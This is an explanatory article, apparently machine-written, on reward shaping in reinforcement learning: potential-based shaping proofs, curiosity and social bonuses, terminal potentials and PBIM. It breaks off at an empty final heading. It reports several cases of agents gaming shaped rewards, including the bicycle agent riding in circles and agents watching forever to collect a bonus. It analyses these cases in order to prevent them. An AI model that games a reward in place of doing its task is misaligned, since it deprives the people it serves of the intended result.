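# Reward shaping with social and curiosity terms in model-based reinforcement learning

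## Environment rewards, added terms and agents that plan with a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In many tasks, these rewards are rare. A robot may receive no reward until it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, and until then its reward is the same whether its movements are good or bad. Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards along the way. A designer may add a social term, which rewards copying or influencing other agents, or a curiosity bonus, which rewards reaching situations that the agent cannot yet predict. Either addition can speed up learning, but it can also make some other behaviour more rewarding than the task.

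### The basic definitions

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which describes its situation, and chooses an *action*. A *transition* function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action, and a *reward* function assigns a number to the step. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example with three states and two actions. One action, taken in one of the states, leads to a particular next state with probability 0.7 and gives a reward of 5, while the other action, taken in another state, can give a reward of −1.

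What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest value of any policy in every state. There may be several optimal policies, and they all share the same value function. Changing the reward function can change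 which policies are optimal, even if the environment otherwise stays the same.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function straight from experience. Q-learning, the textbook case, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The reward appears once, as r. Each estimate is a single number, the expected return from a given state and action onward, and does not indicate what the reward will be for.

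A model-based agent learns a world model that predicts the results of its actions, then uses it to plan or to generate imagined experience for training. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) states that this lets the agent learn more from each interaction than a model-free method, which uses a sample only to update the policy or value function. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model does not have to reconstruct the environment fully and needs only the information that matters for decisions, such as rewards, values and future observations.

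Agents differ in how they turn a model into behaviour. One called PETS samples many action sequences at every step, scores each by its predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans afresh. Another, Dreamer, trains a policy and a value function on trajectories that the model has imagined. The reward therefore has more points of entry than in Q-learning. TD-MPC2, a planning agent that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, take as their base, scores an imagined sequence of H actions as

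Σ γʰr̂ₕ + γᴴQ̂, with h running from 0 to H − 1.

A learned reward model predicts r̂ₕ, and Q̂ is a learned estimate of the return beyond the planning horizon. Both learn from rewards the agent has received. If the goal is more than H steps away and the agent has never received a reward, every sequence scores about zero. The planner then picks its "best" sequences at random, and averaging them produces only noise. This is a large part of why designers add extra reward terms to such agents.

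The transition model learns to predict the next state by supervised learning, with the state that actually followed as the target. This requires no reward, though the reward does affect where the agent goes and hence which data it collects. A planner can therefore, in principle, drop an added term from its score and replan with the same transition model, an option that a model-free agent lacks. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes model-free policies as more tightly coupled to the reward they were trained under. If the planner also uses a learned value function, dropping the term from the score removes only part of its influence. Li and colleagues train both the reward model and the value function on the shaped reward, so the added term would remain in Q̂.

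### The shaped reward

With both kinds of addition, the reward on which the agent trains is

R + w_s·S + w_c·C

where R is the environment reward, S the social term, C the curiosity bonus, and w_s and w_c are their weights. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the convention that goes with such sums: the agent trains on the whole, and the designer judges it on R alone.

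Most curiosity bonuses measure something about the agent's own knowledge. The simplest is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) sorts the bonuses that use a world model into three groups. The first group rewards the agent for the model's current error, or for disagreement within a set of models trained side by side. The second rewards it for how much the model has changed after new data. The third rewards it for features of the environment itself, such as how much the agent's actions can affect what happens next. The choice matters because prediction error can come from randomness in the environment as well as from gaps in the model's knowledge. A bonus for raw error will keep rewarding an agent for watching a screen of random noise, since the noise stays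 unpredictable however long the agent looks at it.

Social terms have less in common with one another. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), the added reward depends on the rewards that the agents in a group have recently received or expect to receive. The driving simulator in *SocialDriveGen* (2025) gives each car an angle φ and a reward equal to cos φ times a measure of its own comfort, safety and rule-keeping plus sin φ times the same measure for others. Changing φ makes the car drive more or less considerately. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) rewards influence. Agent j's influence on agent k is the size of the difference between what k does after a message from j and what k would do on average had j sent something else. An agent can influence others a great deal without doing them any good, so applying a result about one social term to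 another requires an argument.

The best weight for an added term also depends on the task. Nuijten and de Vries gave PETS a bonus for disagreement among its models and searched for the best weight on four standard control problems. The best weight was 10 for swinging up a pendulum, 1 for driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 0.1 for a two-jointed swinging arm and 0 for balancing a pole on a cart. In the pole-balancing problem, random movements already take the pole through the upright position in half of the episodes, so the agent needed little extra exploration.

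A system can use all three rewards without adding them together for one policy. The agents of Kölle and colleagues each have two policies, one for acting and one for sending messages. In the reported runs, the acting policy received the environment reward at weight 1 and the curiosity bonus at weight 0.5, while the message policy received only the influence reward. Latyshev and Panov describe a design that separates the curiosity and environment rewards. An exploration policy trains only on the curiosity reward and gathers data for the world model, while the task policy can train on the environment reward. The formula above applies to whichever policy receives the sum.

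### Rewards and prediction losses

Another common addition, the auxiliary prediction loss, looks similar but works differently. A *loss* is a measure of error that training reduces by adjusting a network's weights. An auxiliary prediction loss trains the agent's network to predict something, such as the next state, alongside its main task. It changes what the network represents but not the reward function, so the agent earns no reward for predicting well.

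Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can matter for learning from others. Suppose an agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal, and only the goal pays. A novice sees an expert open the door. If the novice then ends the episode with a total reward of zero, the standard policy update multiplies every term by that zero, and the demonstration leaves no trace. Ndousse and colleagues therefore added layers that predict the next state from the current state and action, with the average absolute error as the loss:

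J = (1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

The network now predicts the door opening incorrectly, and training on that error improves its world model even when there is no reward. The novice gets no added reward for copying the expert, so it can learn to stop if copying leads to little reward from the environment. A social reward term for imitation would continue to reward copying in that case.

Leaving the reward unchanged does not guarantee a better agent. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) retested this loss in a larger game, and in almost all cases the agents did worse with it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), where agents must keep track of a hidden state, the result depended on the task. On two of the simpler tasks, a prediction loss did not help and could lower the reward. On a harder task, where the observations occasionally revealed the hidden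 state, a second version of the loss raised the average reward from 0.90 to 0.93, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on unfamiliar cases. Those averages come from five training runs, and the runs with the loss varied widely on the unfamiliar cases.

The same quantity can be both part of a world model's training loss and a term added to the reward. In *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), an exploring vehicle's world model makes a prediction before each observation and revises it afterwards. The size of the revision is part of the loss that the model is trained to minimize. Multiplied by a constant and added to the reward, it is also a curiosity bonus, which leads the policy to seek places where the model's predictions still need large revisions. Only its use in the reward can change which policy is optimal.

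### A worked example: watch or go

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in state A has two actions. It can *go* to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Or it can *stay* in A and watch another agent work, which gives an environment reward of 0 and a bonus of b on every step, and it can do this indefinitely.

Going at once is worth 10. Watching forever is worth

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b.

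Watching for n steps and then going is worth 10b + 0.9ⁿ(10 − 10b). When b is below 1, the second term is positive and shrinks with every step of delay, so the agent should go immediately. When b is above 1, the second term is negative and delay moves it closer to zero, so the agent should never go. When b equals 1, all these plans have the same value.

The bonus b can also combine two terms. Watching the other agent earns a social term of 0.6 per step because that agent is an expert, and a curiosity term of 0.6 per step because the expert is hard to predict. With either term alone, watching forever is worth 6, so the agent goes to the goal. With both terms, b is 1.2 and watching forever is worth 12, so the optimal policy for the shaped reward never collects the goal's reward of 10. Its environment return is 0, and its regret, the environment reward lost by not following the better policy,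 is 10. Testing each term separately would not reveal this problem.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. Watching gives the higher return when b exceeds 10(1 − γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99. Either 0.6 term would then be enough by itself.

The agent can still fail to reach the goal when it plans over a short horizon. Suppose it plans five steps ahead, with no learned value for later steps, and replans after every step as PETS does. At b = 1.2, its best plan is to watch four times and go on the fifth step, which is worth about 10.7, compared with 10 for going now. It watches once and replans. The best plan is again to watch four times and then go, so the agent postpones going at every step and never reaches the goal.

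The example assumes that the bonus is permanent and depends only on staying. A bonus that fades as the agent learns adds less total reward for staying. Potential-based shaping bases the added reward on differences in a number assigned to each state, which prevents this kind of gain from standing still.

### Three questions about an added term

To tell whether an added term changes the optimal policy, we compare the decision process with the term to the one without it. We can do this mathematically, without training anything. In the watch-or-go case, the optimal policy stays the same at b = 0.6 but changes at b = 1.2.

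Whether learning gets faster also depends on the learner. Bahrpeyma notes that a proof that the optimum is unchanged establishes safety but not benefit. In the same small example, a bonus of b = 0.6 leaves going as the optimal policy but can slow learning. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. If it happens to watch first, watching then has a positive estimate while going still has zero, so it keeps watching until a random action takes it to the goal. Without the bonus, the two estimates would have stayed equal and the agent would soon have tried both actions.

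The trained agent's environment reward shows whether it does the task, which doesn't always match whether the added term has moved the optimum. At b = 1.2 the optimum has moved, but an agent of the same kind that tries the goal first may keep going there, and so keep doing the task, for a long time because it hasn't yet learned the value of watching. The opposite happened in the experiments of Nuijten and de Vries. Their planning agent with no reason to explore had only the task's own preferences, so its objective was correct by construction. Yet on three of the four problems it never reached the goal region in its tenth episode, while random actions sometimes did. Similarly, PETS without a bonus kept the pendulum upright for none of its tenth episode, compared with 27% of the steps with the bonus at its best weight. The bonus was still on during scoring, so time spent exploring may have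 lowered that figure.

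## Proofs about which fixed added terms leave the optimal policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. To help it learn, they added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent could therefore collect the reward on part of every lap without losing it on the rest, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

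*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between states gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose we add 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If we also subtract 3 for every step back, the round trip totals −2, as it did before we added anything.

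### The 1999 theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. The theorem is that, for any Φ, adding F does not change which policies are optimal.

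The proof is short. Take a run of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because the return discounts it by one more factor of γ, and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every state along the way: its potential enters once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Only the two ends survive:

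Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and −Φ(s₀) is all that remains. The agent cannot choose the state it is already in. Starting from any state s, then, every action and every later policy has its value moved by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the action-value under the shaped reward. The action with the highest value before is still the one with the highest value.

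Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The two shortfalls are equal, so a policy that earns 3 less shaped reward than the best available policy also has a regret of 3 in environment reward.

The watch-or-go example shows this cancellation. With γ = 0.9, an agent in state A can go to a goal for a reward of 10 or stay and watch another agent for a reward of 0. If Φ(A) = −12 and Φ(goal) = 0, each step of watching earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2, the same bonus that kept the agent from ever reaching the goal in the earlier version. But going now earns an extra 12, so it is worth 22 in total, while watching forever is worth 12. Both totals are higher by 12, which is −Φ(A), so going is still better by 10.

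### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary if we assume nothing more about the environment. For any other added term, there is some environment in which the term changes the optimal policy and so may lead to a worse one, though it may do no harm in many others. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* similarly state that the form is unique if we are free to pick the transition probabilities.

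The plain watching bonus of 0.6 per step, with nothing added for going, isn't potential-based, but going remains optimal when the goal reward is 10. If the goal reward is only 5, watching forever is worth 6, so the optimal policy changes. A designer needs to know the goal reward to be sure the plain bonus is safe, but a potential-based term is safe whatever the goal reward is.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the same result through linear programming, which makes it clearer why the form of the added term matters. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then the sum of these frequencies times the rewards. The frequencies are constrained because an agent can leave a state only as often as it has started there or arrived. When Grześ adds a potential-based term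 and applies this constraint, the frequencies cancel in the term's contribution to the return. This leaves only the negative of the starting states' average potential, which no policy can affect.

F must include the discount factor to guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged. If we add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the added term equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which also rewards the agent directly for being in states with high potential. In the watch-or-go example, set Φ(A) = 12 and Φ(goal) = 0. Watching then adds nothing, while going adds −12 and reduces the goal's reward from 10 to −2, so the optimal agent now watches forever.

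### Potentials where an episode ends

Most training runs end after a finite number of steps N, which leaves the final potential term, γᴺΦ(s_N), in the sum of rewards. The agent's actions affect the state s_N in which the run ends, so this term can change which policy is optimal. In a run that never ends, the term goes to zero as N grows.

In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last move to zero, but that only moves the problem to the potentials of the states just before the end. The solution is to set the potential of every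 terminal state to zero. The shaping reward for the last move then cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from the potentials of the states it reached earlier.

The same problem arises with the watch-or-go agent. If Φ(goal) = −12, then for any value of Φ(A), going is worth 10 − 10.8 − Φ(A), or −0.8 − Φ(A), while watching forever is worth −Φ(A), so watching is now better. The harmful bonus of 1.2 for watching and nothing for going also fits the formula, with Φ(A) = −12 and Φ(goal) = −13.3. In tasks that end, the formula F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) therefore does not by itself guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

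Tasks without discounting are an exception. Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the row has only one place to finish, so every route ends with the same 9. The optimal policy also stays the same with several goals if they all have equal potential.

If training stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops counts as terminal for that run, and Grześ requires a potential of zero there too. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

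A model-based agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead cuts off its imagined runs in the same way. Suppose it scores sequences of H actions by their predicted shaped reward alone. The shaping contributes γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), so the planner favours sequences that end in states with high potential. The designer may want this when the goal lies beyond the horizon, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged. Setting the final potential to zero restores the unshaped ranking of plans, but shaping then gives the planner no guidance. TD-MPC2 adds a learned value for the state at the horizon. If that value is accurate for the shaped reward, it contains −Φ(s_H), which cancels the final potential. Until the value is accurate, the potential can affect which plan is chosen.

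Grześ finds a related effect in R-max, a model-based algorithm that treats any state it has rarely tried as if it led to the highest possible return. Its imagined runs end at such states, so if their potentials are zero, shaping doesn't affect where the agent explores, however informative the potentials are elsewhere. To guide exploration, the designer has to give these states nonzero potentials, and Grześ proves that R-max keeps its optimism as long as none is negative.

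With several agents, reward shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Potential-based terms preserve this set even when each agent has a different potential, but this again depends on the potentials of the terminal states. In a two-step game that Grześ analyses, the first agent can secure an outcome of 9 for the pair. If it doesn't, the pair gets 10 or −10, depending on which end state their actions lead to. No equilibrium of the original game ends in the −10 state, because the first agent could take the 9 instead. Giving that state a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium that ends there.

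### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for many learners potential-based shaping does nothing that better starting estimates would not do. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping term and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the environment reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Give both the same experience. The correction that the shaped agent makes to its estimate is proportional to

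r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped agent's estimates already include the potentials. In each update, the estimate for the next state adds γΦ(s′) and the current estimate subtracts Φ(s), so the correction is the same as the shaped agent's. By induction, the two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that compares actions by the gaps between their estimates. The usual ways of choosing actions all work like this, including taking the action with the highest estimate except for an occasional random choice, so the two agents behave identically throughout learning.

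For a problem small enough to store one estimate per state and action, we could therefore initialize the table of estimates with the potential's values instead of adding shaping rewards. The equivalence also explains why the optimal value function is a good choice for the potential Φ. With that choice, the best attainable shaped return is zero from every state, and the agent only has to learn which actions achieve it. Ng and colleagues used rough guesses of that function as their potentials. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, their guess was −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

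The result doesn't carry over unchanged to potentials that change during learning, or to neural networks, where no one can set the estimate for each state separately.

A designer may want to recommend an action and not just a state. A later extension therefore defines potentials over state-action pairs, with the added term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. In the watch-or-go example, going is worth 10 and watching once before going is worth 9. If going has a potential of 12 and watching has a potential of 0, the shaped values are −2 and 9, and an agent that takes the higher one will watch. Adding the potentials back restores 10 and 9. Potentials can also depend on the agent's history, which curiosity bonuses require because a place becomes less novel with each visit.

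### A conversion of advice that failed

People usually give advice as a reward for doing something, such as "move right", and seldom as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such reward, which they wrote as R†, into a potential. The agent learns a second value function Φ alongside its main one, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

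Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping term thus delivers the advice that the expert gave, apparently with the protection of the 1999 theorem.

This equation alone was reason for suspicion. If the shaping term averages to R†, the agent is in effect training on R + R†, and for an arbitrary R† that sum can have a different optimal policy.

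Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. Since Φ changes as the agent learns, the added term at time t is γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues summed these terms from time 0, obtained −Φ₀(s, a), and concluded that no correction was needed if Φ started at zero. But that sum is correct only for the agent's first state and action. For an action considered at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a). By then learning has changed Φ, so it is no longer zero and differs from one action to the next.

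The original experiments had not exposed the problem because they tested good advice, which can't show whether a method protects the agent from bad advice. In one, on a 20 × 20 grid, the advice rewarded moves right and down, towards the goal. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus got worse over time as it learned to keep collecting the bonus without finishing. An agent that received the converted advice learned faster than one that received no advice.

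Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, where their expert gave 1 for every move away from the goal. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent with the converted advice did not settle on the optimal policy, even when they raised its initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. It found the optimal policy when they added the current Φₜ back before each choice, as the corrected proof requires. With good advice, however, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice drives Φ further and further below zero, so adding back the latest value subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which discourages the recommended action.

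They then proposed leaving the reward unchanged. The agent learns its ordinary values from the environment reward, learns Φ separately, and lets Φ influence only its choice of action, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. In their tests, this method learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with bad advice. However, they chose the length of the fade separately for each case. The best settings were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so someone who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess the length.

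### All the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies

The necessity result concerns terms that have to be safe in every environment. If the environment is known, many more changes are safe, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which. A new reward R₂ has the same set of optimal policies as the original one if and only if there is a function Ψ over states such that, for every state s and action a,

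E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under the original reward. The expectation E is over the next state s′.

Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. We can choose any values for the states and make a suboptimal action better or worse by any amount, as long as the optimal actions stay tied for best and every other action stays strictly below them. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which Ψ is the old optimal value function minus Φ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is another special case.

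We can test the plain watching bonus b against this condition with Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(goal) = 0. Going gives 10, which equals Ψ(A), as the condition requires. Watching gives b + 0.9 × 10, which is below 10 only if b < 1. Comparing the returns directly gives the same threshold. At b = 1, watching ties with going, so the set of optimal policies grows.

To apply the condition, though, we must already know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping. It also depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that a change that makes no difference under one set of probabilities can produce any expected rewards whatever in the places where another set differs. This matters for an agent that trains in a learned world model, whose probabilities are never quite right. The telescoping proof makes no use of the transition probabilities,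 so a potential-based term is as safe inside an inaccurate model as outside it. (The policy that is optimal in the model may still be a poor one in the world.)

An added term that keeps the optimal policies can still change the behavior of the many agents that don't aim to follow one exactly. Some agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that rise with the actions' values. Skalse and colleagues examined two standard rules of this kind. They showed that the only reward changes that preserve these probabilities are potential-based shaping and changes that preserve the expected reward of every action in every state. With b = 0.6, going is still the optimal action, but its lead over watching falls from 1 to 0.4. An agent that chooses in proportion to the exponential of each action's value would watch 27% of the time without the bonus and 40% with it. Potential-based shaping would leave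 the figure at 27%, because it preserves the gaps between action values as well as their order. Some measures of distance between reward functions therefore ignore differences due to potential-based shaping.

### Learning speed and behaviour before convergence

These proofs don't cover how an agent behaves while it is learning or how long learning takes. In the watch-or-go example, set Φ(A) = −6 and Φ(goal) = 0. The resulting term provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it gives 0.6 for every step of watching, so a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero can get stuck watching, just as it can with the plain bonus of 0.6. With Φ(A) = 5, watching gives −0.5, so the agent tries going next, receives 5 and keeps going. In Wiewiora's terms, the first agent starts out too pessimistic and the second more optimistic. He cites earlier results showing that when an agent must find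 a goal, estimates that start too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while optimistic estimates keep it polynomial if moves are deterministic.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. They first tested a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal value function as the potential, which should be the ideal case. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other move has less. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. At −1, whichever action it tried first looked good, and at 1 it had to try all the actions, perhaps several times. At 0, it converged quickly, but its behaviour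 took a long time to become stable. At 0.01, it converged quickly and its behaviour became stable sooner.

The starting estimates of a neural network are hard to control, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward for each ordinary step by b, which can be chosen to offset a mismatch between the step reward and the starting estimates. Multiplying the potential can't do this. In tasks with a goal, the range of the potentials must also be no wider than the difference between the goal's reward and an ordinary step's reward, or the first visit to the goal will look like a loss. This happens in the watch-or-go example with Φ(A) = 12, where going gives −2 and watching gives −1.2.

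On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching offset found the optimal policy quickly, while those with any other tested offset did not find it within 250,000 steps. On a grid where each step gave a reward of -1, the matching offset either worked very quickly or failed throughout training. The terminal potential has to stay at zero while the offset makes the potentials of all other states strongly negative, so an agent gets a large reward for ending the episode anywhere, including at the time limit. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. When Müller and Kudenko trained neural networks on a task where a car must build up speed to leave a valley, only offsets of 0 and 1 gave reliable solutions, and 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, gave the best.

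They also describe a limitation of smoothly varying potentials. When Φ is positive, a move that raises it by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ gets a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 50, the agent is penalized for any increase smaller than about 0.5. The optimal policy is unaffected because later rewards make up for the loss, but early in training the agent's value estimates don't yet reflect those rewards. Müller and Kudenko use exponentially growing potentials to reduce the problem.

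Most of the early reports of faster learning came from grids and other small problems. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They took three common shaping rewards, for an upright body, a set height and tidy joint angles, and added them either directly or in potential-based form. Over ten training runs of each kind, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. It was easier to tune, because its results changed far less than those of the direct version when they varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The direct version kept the robot closer to the set height of 0.60 metres, averaging 0.596 metres compared with 0.639 for the potential-based version.

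However, the method they tested wasn't strictly policy-invariant. Training was unstable when the shaping term used the task's discount factor of 0.99, so they used 1 in the shaping term instead. By the calculation above, this adds a direct reward of 1% of the potential on every step. That reward is small compared with the full direct rewards and probably changed little, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

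The learning algorithm can also weaken the signal. Q-learning updates its estimates from single steps, and each update includes one shaping term. Other algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, estimate an action's value from the rewards over many following steps. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* that the intermediate potentials then cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) over n steps. Over a whole episode with a terminal potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent did, so the cancellation that proves the theorem also removes the guidance. Jeon and colleagues used PPO, which may partly explain why they saw so little gain in speed.

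Juliani and colleagues chose soft actor-critic, an algorithm based on learned action-values, to avoid this. They learned their potentials from recorded data and tested them in 18 simulated control settings where the agent could not see some of the sensor readings. With potentials from a method designed to account for the hidden readings, the best score averaged 1.29 times that of an unshaped agent, though the median was 1.09. With potentials from a standard method that does not account for hidden readings, the average was 0.85. In one setting, a one-legged hopping robot scored 3,321 without shaping and 1,038 with the standard method's potentials after a million training steps, even though the theorem guarantees the same optimal policy in both cases.

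## Curiosity bonuses that depend on the agent's history: proofs and small tests

A curiosity bonus usually shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place. Suppose the bonus for entering a room is 1 divided by the number of visits so far. The same move into the room then adds 1 to the reward the first time, 1/2 the second and 1/3 the third. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover this bonus, because in that theorem each state has a fixed potential and the added term for a given move is always the same.

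Shrinking the bonus limits the harm but doesn't remove it. In the watch-or-go example, going straight to the goal is worth 10, and each step of watching first lowers that by 1. If the nth step of watching gives a bonus of 1.2/n, the first bonus, 1.2, exceeds this loss, but the second, 0.6, does not. The optimal policy for the shaped reward therefore watches once and then goes, with a regret of 1, compared with 10 when the bonus of 1.2 was permanent. If the count restarts in every episode, the agent loses that 1 in every episode, however long it trains. If the count carries over, the agent has no reason to watch again after the first time.

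A potential can change during learning without doing harm. Bahrpeyma sets out a result that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, in which the added term is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Here Φₜ is the potential function in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it reaches s′. The next step subtracts the same Φₜ₊₁(s′), so the sum still telescopes. A plain visit bonus doesn't telescope, because it adds reward when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts nothing when the agent leaves.

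### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a way to convert most curiosity bonuses into a safe form. They call it potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. ("Intrinsic motivation" is the field's name for rewards that an agent computes for itself, such as curiosity bonuses.)

Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t, and let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then Uₜ = Fₜ + γUₜ₊₁, which rearranges to

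Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁.

With Φₜ = −Uₜ, this is already the potential-based form. Uₜ depends on the future, but the agent doesn't need to compute it, because only the difference enters its reward, and that difference is the bonus it has just received.

In an episode of N steps, shaping changes the return from step t onward by γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ. The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this quantity doesn't depend on the action taken at step t. With a plain bonus, −Φₜ is the sum of all bonuses still to come, which the agent's actions affect. Φ_N is already zero in this case, so Grześ's remedy of setting the final potential to zero changes nothing. PBIM instead sets the final potential to −U₀/γᴺ. Both terms then depend on the agent's later actions, but the dependence cancels. This leaves the negative of the bonuses collected before step t, scaled up for the discounting since then, which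 later actions can't change.

In practice, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step. There it receives no bonus and pays back everything it has collected:

F′ at the last step = −Σ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺFₙ, with n running from 0 to N − 2.

The negative powers of γ enlarge each repayment so that, after discounting, it equals the original bonus.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts and prediction errors meet this condition, but empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's future actions could have a large effect, generally doesn't. The proof also requires the episode to end, because PBIM subtracts the earlier bonuses at the final step. An agent that watches forever never reaches that step, so PBIM would protect the watch-or-go agent only if the designer added a time limit.

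### Choosing when to repay

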